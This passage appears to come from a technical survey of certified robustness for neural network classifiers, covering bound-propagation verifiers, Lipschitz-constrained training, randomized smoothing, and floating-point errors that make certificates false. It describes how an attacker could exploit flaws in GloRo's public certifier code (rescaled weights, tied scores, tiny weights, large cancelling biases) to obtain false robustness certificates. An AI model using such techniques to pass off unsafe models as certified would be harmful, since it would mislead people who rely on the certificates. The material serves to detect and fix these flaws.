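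Splitting the neurons into cases removes the rest of the slack:

- If the first neuron is off, the margin is at least 1.5 − 2R, even with the second neuron still relaxed.
- If the first is on and the second off, the margin is again at least 1.5 − 2R.
- If both are on, the margin is 2 − 2·x1, which is at least 1 − 2R.

All three are positive for any R below 0.5, so the certificate equals the true radius.

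A verifier that works this way only has to show that the lowest margin in the ball is above zero, so it doesn't matter how steep the margin is where it is still large. A Lipschitz bound has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, and computing it also means bounding the backward pass. Tools built to certify labels, such as α,β-CROWN, therefore bound the margin directly. Each check tests a single radius, so a user who wants to know how large a radius the tool can certify can repeat the check by bisection.

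α,β-CROWN is named after two refinements of linear bound propagation. The line below an unstable ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1, and α-CROWN tunes that slope separately for each neuron. β-CROWN adds to the bound the conditions that define each case of a split, such as a pre-activation being at least zero. In the two-input example, splitting closes the gap. Tuning can't help there, because the margin subtracts both ReLUs, so its lower bound depends only on their upper lines.

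Splitting also limits these verifiers, since the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* tested α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and a limit of 300 seconds. On an adversarially trained network with 17 million parameters, accuracy under a PGD attack with 100 restarts was 74.1%, but the verifier certified only 0.2% of the 1,000 images it tried, so most images were neither successfully attacked nor certified. On a network with only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, accuracy under PGD was 63.0% and the verifier certified 36.7% of images.

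### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

One approach is to change the network so that the verifier has fewer ReLUs to split. Linearity grafting replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, with learned slope γ and offset ω, which need no relaxation or splitting. The 2025 method mostly selects neurons that are often unstable and whose wide range is multiplied by a large outgoing weight, because their relaxation errors loosen the next layer's bounds the most. It then fine-tunes the network with adversarial training.

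The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Ordinary accuracy is measured on unperturbed test images. The grafted versions also had small weights removed and were trained with a penalty that pushes the remaining neurons towards being always on or always off.

| Network | Version | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
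| CNN-B (small) | adversarially trained | 80.1 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| CNN-B (small) | grafted | 71.1 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 3.8 |
| ConvBig | adversarially trained | 86.8 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 17.8 |
| ConvBig | grafted | 69.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 2.9 |
| ConvHuge (17 million parameters) | adversarially trained | 89.6 | 74.1 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| ConvHuge (17 million parameters) | grafted | 68.9 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 1.2 |

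Grafting brings certified accuracy within about five points of the PGD upper bound, but ConvHuge loses more than 20 points of ordinary accuracy and does slightly worse than the small network. At 8/255, the grafted CNN-B reached 21.4% certified accuracy and 49.8% ordinary accuracy. The selection rule also failed on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where it certified 81.8%, compared with 95.3% for an older grafting method.

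In the paper's comparison on CNN-B at 2/255, two of the three training methods that put proved bounds into the loss beat the grafted network. The better of the two certified 58.3% with 71.0% ordinary accuracy, but it took 184 minutes to train, compared with 39 for a grafted version without the extra penalty. The third method, interval bound propagation, certified only 49.5%.

The grafting paper also claims to prove that replacing an unstable ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 can never raise the local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the exact constant. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−1 − x), from the discussion of LipSDP, never has a slope above 1, because its two neurons are never active at the same time. Replacing both ReLUs with the identity gives 2x, which has slope 2. The measured constant of CNN-B did fall from 65.95 to 16.63, but that was after fine-tuning, and the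 lemma doesn't guarantee it.

### Training against the bound

The methods in the rest of this section mostly certify ℓ2 radii, usually 36/255 (about 0.141) with pixel values from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR image, this guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, so the percentages below aren't comparable with those in the table above.

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, uses a network's global Lipschitz bound during training. As Brau and colleagues describe it, GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. If the extra class scores highest, the prediction is not certified at that radius. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss then pushes the correct class's score above the extra class's, which can happen through larger margins or a smaller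 L. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the correct class must lead the runner-up by 0.2 to be certified.

GloRo's L is a product of layer norms, so it doesn't depend on which neurons are on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the product local in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. For each training image, they find the neurons whose output can't change within the ball and delete the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices. Deleting them can't increase a matrix's operator norm, so the new product is never larger than the global one.

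At (0, 1) in the two-input network, deleting the neuron that is always off leaves layers with norms √2 and 1, so this method gives the same bound of √2 as the local version of LipSDP. The method doesn't help at (0.5, 0), because the outputs of neurons that are always on still change with the input, so those neurons can't be deleted.

To create more neurons that can be deleted, Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU a learned ceiling. A neuron whose pre-activation stays above the ceiling has a constant output, like one that is always off. An additional loss term trains the network to keep pre-activations either above the ceiling or below zero.

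Most of the benefit came from training with the local bound rather than computing it afterwards. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, an existing network trained with a global bound had 51.3% certified accuracy. Recomputing its certificates with the local bound raised this to 51.8%. Training the same architecture with the local bound raised it to 54.3%, and raised ordinary accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%. In the new network, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of images, so only 3.3 points depended on the local calculation at test time.

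The choice of activation function made a bigger difference. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised GloRo's certified accuracy from 49.3% to 58.4% in the same comparison. MaxMin only reorders pairs of values, so it preserves the length of the gradient, whereas a ReLU that is off blocks its part of the gradient. Training has more of the permitted slope to use when the layers don't waste it. (Brau and colleagues cite a more recent proof that ReLU networks with skip connections can also approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, so the disadvantage isn't inherent to ReLU.)

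### Layers that preserve distances

Much of the slack in the layer product comes from layers whose directions of greatest stretch don't line up. An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another. The first layer of the two-input network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why its layer product was exact for ℓ2. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a certificate then takes one run of the network and one division.

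The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each weight matrix of their network, BRONet, from an unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses every vector in the space that V's columns span and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged, so it preserves length for any V with independent columns. The formula is exact, whereas some earlier constructions used iterative approximations that could leave the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. For convolutions, BRONet takes a Fourier transform and applies the formula separately at each spatial frequency.

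A formula for generating orthogonal matrices can be useful even if it can't produce all of them. BRONet's matrices are always symmetric, and the older Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, as Luo and colleagues point out. Stacking layers makes up for some of what a single layer can't represent.

BRONet also changes the loss to a logit annealing loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class gains probability, so images that already have a large margin contribute less to training. On ImageNet at 36/255, switching to this loss raised a baseline's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. A distance-preserving pooling layer added 0.5 points and the new orthogonal layers another 0.5, so the loss accounts for more than half of the improvement.

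*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the optimiser to keep the matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies the current matrix by a nearly orthogonal one, computed from the first few terms of a series. Small errors build up, so once per pass through the data the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also uses no learned convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to one channel, with wrap-around at the image's edges, preserves distances only if it has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some of the results by one position to combine neighbouring parts of the image. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. These operations are simple enough to scale the network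 to two billion parameters.

These are percentages for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 radii. Huang and colleagues ran the first four rows on one architecture. A dash means they did not report that radius.

| Network | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, ReLU | no | 70.7 | 49.3 | – |
| GloRo, MaxMin | no | 77.0 | 58.4 | – |
| Local bounds, ReLU | no | 70.7 | 54.3 | – |
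| Local bounds, MaxMin | no | 77.4 | 60.7 | – |
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

The generated images come from a diffusion model trained to imitate the dataset. Adding four million of them to BRONet's training data raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Growing from 50,000 images to about four million takes more than six doublings, so the generated images helped far less than they would have at that rate.

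Results on ImageNet are much lower. The largest LipNeXt model certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3% over earlier work, which is right if the comparison is limited to models trained without generated images. BRONet, trained with generated images, had already certified 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's lead is clearer at a radius of 1, where it certified 22.4% and the earlier model in the comparison certified 14.2%.

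### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself restrict which labels a network can give, because dividing all the scores of any network with a finite constant L by L gives a constant of at most 1 and leaves every label the same. Also training for large margins under that constant lowers accuracy, because the network then has to keep its decision boundary away from the training images instead of fitting it closely around them.

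How much ordinary accuracy is lost depends on the radius. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet model for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1, and their ordinary accuracies were 57.0% and 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL reached a certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255 without generated images, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt. Loss functions for these networks usually have an offset or a temperature that adjusts this trade-off, so certified accuracy is hard to judge without also knowing ordinary accuracy.

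Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limited capacity. They show that if the network's Rademacher complexity is small, the training loss on margins can't fall far below the test error. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They then bound it by L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the target margin in the loss. A mid-grey CIFAR image has length 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 1 the bound is about 28. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, which already limits the complexity to 1, so the bound is uninformative at this scale.

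Experiments give stronger evidence for the capacity explanation than the theorem does. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small dataset. Larger models and more data may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, though neither has recovered all of it so far.

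### Attention layers

The networks above avoid attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. An attention layer computes weighted averages of its input vectors, called tokens, with weights that depend on products between tokens. This makes its slope grow with the size of the tokens, so standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

For example, if the input is three single-number tokens, t, a and −a, and all learned weights are 1, the output for the first token is the average of the three, weighted in proportion to exp(t·t), exp(t·a) and exp(−t·a). At t = 0, the slope of this output with respect to t is (1 + 2a²)/3. The slope is 1 for a = 1 and 67 for a = 10, and it grows without limit as a increases.

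A local constant still exists in any ball because the tokens are bounded there, but the low-compute method of multiplying one global constant per layer fails. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, adds to the problem because its slope becomes very large when a token's entries are nearly equal.

One replacement for dot-product attention bases the attention weights on the squared distance between tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant that grows with input length. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces the normalisation and skip connections. Brau and colleagues say these designs have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

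### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any base classifier, whatever its architecture. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give the noisy input.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning label A, and p_B the probability for the strongest rival. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Brau and colleagues explain smoothing as a Lipschitz bound: for any base classifier, however steep or discontinuous, Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Treating these transformed probabilities as scores gives a margin of Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing one by the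 other gives the certified ℓ2 radius

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the case where the base classifier has two labels and a flat boundary at distance d from the input. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so p_A = Φ(d/σ) and p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula returns exactly d. If the boundary has another shape but p_A at the input is the same, p_A can't fall faster as the input moves than it does with a flat one, so the radius is still valid.

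The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If all n noisy copies get label A, then at 99.9% confidence p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) and p_B is at most 1 minus that. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. These are the largest radii possible for those sample sizes, because the vote is unanimous, and 100 times as much computation increases the radius by only about half. At this confidence level, up to one in a thousand certificates may be wrong.

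Smoothing, like CLEVER, relies on random samples, but it allows for what they may have missed. The 3,072-coordinate model with the hidden steep region had a CLEVER score of 0.1 in ℓ∞, about twice its true radius of 0.0502. Its boundary is flat, so the smoothed classifier gives the same labels. With σ = 0.5, the noise crosses the boundary only about once in 80 million draws, so 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all agree. Smoothing would then certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.91, which guarantees 0.034 in ℓ∞. This is smaller than the true radius because the formula allows for a boundary just far enough away for every sample to have missed it.

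The certificate generally applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may give a wrong label in a thin region right beside the image. If the noise rarely lands in that region, the vote hardly changes and the certified radius may be large, even though the base classifier used alone would fail there. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier many times per image.

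The base classifier must also classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compiles ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 in which smoothing with uniform noise certified 10.2% of images at a radius of 0.5, about what guessing would achieve, when the base classifier had only ordinary training. Training on noisy images raised this to 69.8%. The paper reports that its own method, which replaces part of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

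*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders for ℓ2 certificates. For ℓ∞, it cites work that converts smoothing's ℓ2 radii by dividing them by the square root of the number of coordinates. The radius of 0.64 from the example above becomes 2.9/255 on a CIFAR image but 0.4/255 on an ImageNet image, which is less than half of one brightness level.

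## When a computed certificate is wrong

The theorem behind a certificate assumes exact real arithmetic. The program that computes the certificate rounds numbers, stops iterating after finitely many steps and may contain bugs, any of which can make the reported radius larger than the theorem allows. The network also rounds when it runs, so the deployed classifier differs slightly from the function in the proof. Many verifiers ignore both kinds of rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN among those that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

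### Norms that come out too small

Multiplying layer norms requires the operator norm of each weight matrix M, which for ℓ2 is its largest singular value. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate it, starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is the length of Mv.

A matrix can't stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its operator norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the radius too large. If the estimate for each of 50 layers is 0.5% too low, the product is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.778, times the correct value, and the radius is 28% too large.

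It can also be hard to tell when to stop iterating. For example, the matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9 has norm 1. If the iteration starts from (0.1, 0.995), the first step moves the estimate from 0.9011 to 0.9016. A rule that stops when the estimate barely changes could stop there, with an estimate about 10% too low. After ten steps the estimate is still 0.942.

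Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. The bound is loose at first, but replacing M with MᵀM squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After n replacements, the bound is the 1/2ⁿ power of the final matrix's Frobenius norm.

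For the same matrix, the bounds after zero to four replacements are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Stopping early now gives a smaller but still valid radius. The bound also converges quickly for larger matrices. If a matrix has at most 128 nonzero singular values, the bound after 11 replacements is at most 0.12% too high.

### Three flaws in a reference certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the public code for GloRo, the training method that adds an extra class for uncertified predictions. They found three faults that an attacker could exploit, in addition to the code's reliance on power iteration.

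One fault is in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, MᵀM multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than the added 10⁻⁹. The vector's length, which should be 1 after each step, is then about 0.09 after one step and 0.009 after two. For this layer, the code returned a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

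To show how bad this could get, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. In a ReLU network without biases, this leaves every score the same, and it doesn't meaningfully change the true Lipschitz constants. The computed constants, however, became very small. The code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified. (Brau and colleagues write that the share with adversarial examples was greater than 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.)

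A separate fault occurs when scores tie. When computing the extra class's score, the code should leave out only the winning class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no class is left to compare with the winner, so the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the true radius may be zero. Someone who knows the model's weights can search for such an input by gradient descent. This search succeeded on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

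The third fault comes from rounding. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input, two scores, and weights of plus and minus 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal number in single precision. The label depends on the sign of the input, so the true radius at zero is zero. The correct Lipschitz constant for the margin is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computed it as 0 and certified every prediction at every radius. This probably happened because squaring such a small number in single precision gives exactly zero.

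### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a written specification. Their specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at some radius, every input that produces those scores keeps its label within that radius. The program doesn't need the input because it uses global Lipschitz constants.

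The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic doesn't round. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each Gram step and adds a bound on the resulting error. For each pair of classes, it bounds the Lipschitz constant with the same product of norms that Tsuzuku and colleagues used.

The program computes square roots with Heron's method, which also approaches the answer from above. On the network with tiny weights, it returned a constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is valid but far too large. The excess comes from the square root routine, which starts at 1, roughly halves its estimate at each step, and stops when a step changes the estimate by less than 10⁻¹¹.

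On models trained normally with GloRo, the verified program certified almost as many predictions as the original code. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were actually robust. The largest gap between the two programs was 0.30 percentage points, on CIFAR-10. The flaws therefore matter most when the weights are unusual or come from someone with a reason to tamper with them, and they are not evidence that GloRo's ordinary results were badly wrong.

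The slowest step is computing the norms with exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms. The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

### Networks that round

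Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding in a network can lead exact verifiers to issue false certificates. Lipschitz certificates usually have slack, which might have been enough to keep them correct despite rounding. Murray tested this on the verified certifier, using the same three image models.

A counterexample here is a pair of inputs, x and x′, no more than ε apart, where the certifier certifies x at radius ε but the network, run in ordinary computer arithmetic, gives x′ a different label from x. Murray rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic, including the distance between the inputs.

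The first search started from test images, moved to the decision boundary and looked for pairs on either side of it. It found counterexamples for every model in all three number formats, and Murray stopped at 30 for each combination:

| Number format | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| half precision (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| single precision (32 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
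| double precision (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Slack fails to protect these certificates because the margin shrinks to zero near the boundary while the rounding error does not. In single precision, the radii are far smaller than one brightness level of an 8-bit image (about 0.004), but the largest radius in half precision is more than twice that.

The second search covered cases a user would care about. It took test images certified at the models' standard radii and used PGD to look for another 8-bit image with a different label. It found none for the three ordinary models, which were run in single precision.

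To make rounding worse, Murray then gave every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of at least one million, and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes very little, and the Lipschitz constants don't depend on biases. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so much of the signal is lost before the large numbers cancel. The biased MNIST model still had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% before.

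| Model | ℓ2 radius | False certificates found, ordinary model | False certificates found, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified test images, and they are minimum failure rates because the search can miss counterexamples. The verified program's specification doesn't cover biases, although the underlying theorem does, so the biased models fall outside the specification. This limitation doesn't apply to the counterexamples on the ordinary models.

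At standard radii, every false certificate found was on a specially built model. Someone who trains a network and runs it in single precision therefore has little reason to worry about rounding. But checking a downloaded network's accuracy or Lipschitz constant can't rule out false certificates caused by rounding.

### Allowing for the rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. The computed network changes in small jumps, as the discussion of CLEVER noted, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. The label is certified at radius ε if, for every rival class,

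computed margin at x − L·ε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0.

E(x) bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds this for every input in the ball. The proof uses E(x) to get from the computed margin at x to the exact one, L to bound how much the exact margin changes between x and x′, and E(ball) to get from the exact margin at x′ back to the computed one.

Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies an incoming error by at most roughly the layer's operator norm. It then adds a new error that grows with the size of its inputs and weights, the number of terms in each sum, and the relative error of a single rounding, which is at most 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in half precision. The method also checks that no input in the ball can make any number in the calculation too large for its format.

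The allowances make certification harder. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for single-precision networks. The version of EMNIST used here has handwritten characters in 62 classes. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example. The measurements are rescaled to a common spread, so the radius for HIGGS isn't in pixel units.

| Model | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With extra measurements |
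|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |

The extra measurements come from running the network in double precision before deployment. The observed difference between the two runs replaces most of the worst-case bound at x, and the observed sizes of the layers' outputs tighten the bound for the ball around x.

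CIFAR-10 loses far more than the other datasets because its images are long vectors with a small certified radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. On average, the rounding allowance was 1.09 times L·ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times L·ε for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

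The method rejected every counterexample from both searches. It certified nothing on the biased models at the standard radii, and nothing at all in half precision. Murray's program rejects any network where the number of terms times the relative error reaches 1. For the input layer of the CIFAR-10 network in half precision, this product is 3,072/2,048 = 1.5.

Murray also replaced exact fractions in Gram iteration with double-precision arithmetic and a bound on its rounding error. This reduced the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds, with almost identical results. Each certificate then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds.

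ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding error, lost much more certified accuracy on most of these networks. In Murray's comparison on five image models, ERAN kept 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on the others, even with settings that underestimated the rounding error. Murray's method kept at least 76.6% on every model. All five models were trained with GloRo, which keeps the global Lipschitz constant small and so favours Murray's method.

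Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified. The proof also assumes standard rounding rules, so a certificate for rounded arithmetic is valid only for software that follows them, and not all software does. In single and double precision, for example, TensorFlow replaces extremely small results with zero, a case that Murray covers only with a hand-written proof. Murray also cites Szász and colleagues, who built networks with hidden behaviour that a change in precision or in the order of additions can trigger.

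### Training in reduced precision

Rounding errors may also arise while large Lipschitz networks are being trained. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses reduced precision to keep its matrices orthogonal with less computation, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

Rounding the weights of an orthogonal layer can raise its Lipschitz constant above 1. Storing an orthogonal 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in half precision changes each entry by a relative error of at most about 2⁻¹¹. The Frobenius norm of the matrix is 32, so the operator norm of the change is at most 32/2,048, or about 0.016, and the layer's Lipschitz constant could be as high as about 1.016. In the worst case, 50 such layers would have a combined constant of about 2.17, and a certified radius that assumed a constant of 1 would be more than twice as large as it should be.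 Rounding errors usually partly cancel, so a typical network's constant should be much closer to 1. This calculation doesn't measure the error in LipNeXt.

Certificates can still be valid after reduced-precision training. A user can bound the norms of the stored weights in higher precision, then divide the radius by the product of those bounds to correct for any drift away from orthogonality. The radius still needs a separate allowance for rounding errors when the trained network runs.

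### Checks that a user can run

Users can check certificates by attacking the network inside the certified radii. A single success proves that a certificate is false. The attack should test the deployed network in its actual number format, and the user should measure the final distance in higher precision. This check would have immediately exposed the problem with the rescaled MNIST model. Inputs very close to the decision boundary are worth including, because errors that are negligible elsewhere can exceed the margin there.

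If the constants or radii change noticeably when **recomputed in double precision**, the original ones are unreliable. It also helps to run the network in both formats and compare the margins at x. A difference close to the certificate's spare margin, which is the margin at x minus L·ε, is a warning. Even if the difference is small at x, it may be larger elsewhere in the ball, which is why Murray's method needs E(ball).

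Gram iteration bounds the layer norms from above, so it can replace power iteration in the final calculation, even if training used power iteration. Running both is more informative, because the true norm lies between the two results, apart from rounding. Even small gaps matter in a deep network because the layer norms multiply.

**A network with a known constant can expose errors in a program.** The two-input network from the first section has an ℓ2 constant of 2 and a true radius of 0.5 at (0.5, 0), so any larger certified radius there is wrong. At (1, 0) the two classes tie, so the true radius is zero, but a program with GloRo's tie fault would certify this input at any radius. Another test multiplies the first layer's weights by 2⁻²⁰ and class B's last-layer weights by 2²⁰, which leaves the scores and the true radius unchanged. In the first layer, MᵀM then multiplies every vector by about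 1.8 × 10⁻¹², far below the 10⁻⁹ that GloRo's code adds, so a program with that fault would report too large a radius.

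## Comparing robustness claims across models

At any input, a certificate and a successful attack place a model's true radius between two numbers, so comparing two models means comparing two intervals. These figures show that model A is more robust than model B at that input only if A's certificate exceeds B's attack distance. In that case,

A's true radius ≥ A's certificate > B's attack distance ≥ B's true radius.

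Robustness figures for different models can be compared only if they are for the same input and in the same norm and units. A sampled estimate such as a CLEVER score can't replace a lower or upper bound on the true radius, because it may be above or below that radius.

### Overlapping and separate intervals

Suppose the true robustness radius lies in [0.3, 0.8] for model A and [0.4, 0.5] for model B. B has the larger certificate and A has the larger attack distance, but neither figure establishes which model is more robust. If B's true radius is 0.45, A's could be 0.35, making A less robust, or 0.7, making it more robust.

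More work on A could settle the question. If a stronger attack changes A's label at 0.35, A's interval shrinks to [0.3, 0.35] and lies entirely below B's. B is then more robust at this input, by 0.05 to 0.2. If instead a tighter bound raises A's certificate to 0.6, A is more robust.

Brau and colleagues plot a case in which the intervals do not overlap. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. In the same plot, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified distance of about 0.24, so it is at least 3.4 times as robust on this image. Yet its margin is about 0.24 × √2 = 0.34, roughly one thirtieth of the ResNet's.

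The same rule applies to a whole test set at a fixed radius. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's robust accuracy under attack, A classifies more images both correctly and robustly than B does. This compares only totals, so B may still be more robust on many individual images.

### Easier to analyse, or harder to attack

A certificate depends on the bounding method as well as the model, and the earlier results for linearity grafting show how much this can matter. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the share of images classified both correctly and robustly is between 52.0% and 56.4% for the small grafted network and between 0.2% and 74.1% for the large adversarially trained one. Either network could therefore be more robust, but the certified figures show that the grafted one is much easier to verify.

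Two networks with identical scores on every input can have different certificates. In the two-input network from the first section, each input coordinate x can be replaced with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The scores stay the same, but the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms rises from 2 to 4. At (0.5, 0), the layer-product certificate therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the true radius is still 0.5.

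A model may show a larger attack distance only because the attack worked less well on it. For example, rescaling a model's scores can be enough to stop an ordinary PGD attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard AutoAttack evaluation can't distinguish between them.

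One study measured how much attack strength varies from model to model. For each image, it took the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in a large pool, and used these distances to draw the best available curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. An attack scores 100% on a model if its own curve matches this one throughout. In ℓ2, AutoAttack's scores on 13 models ranged from 93.7% to almost 100%. Part of the difference between two models' AutoAttack results can therefore come from the attack.

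These scores are relative to the pool, so even 100% doesn't mean that an attack found the true radius. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues reconstructed its curve by interpolating between about ten budgets, which may have affected its scores slightly.
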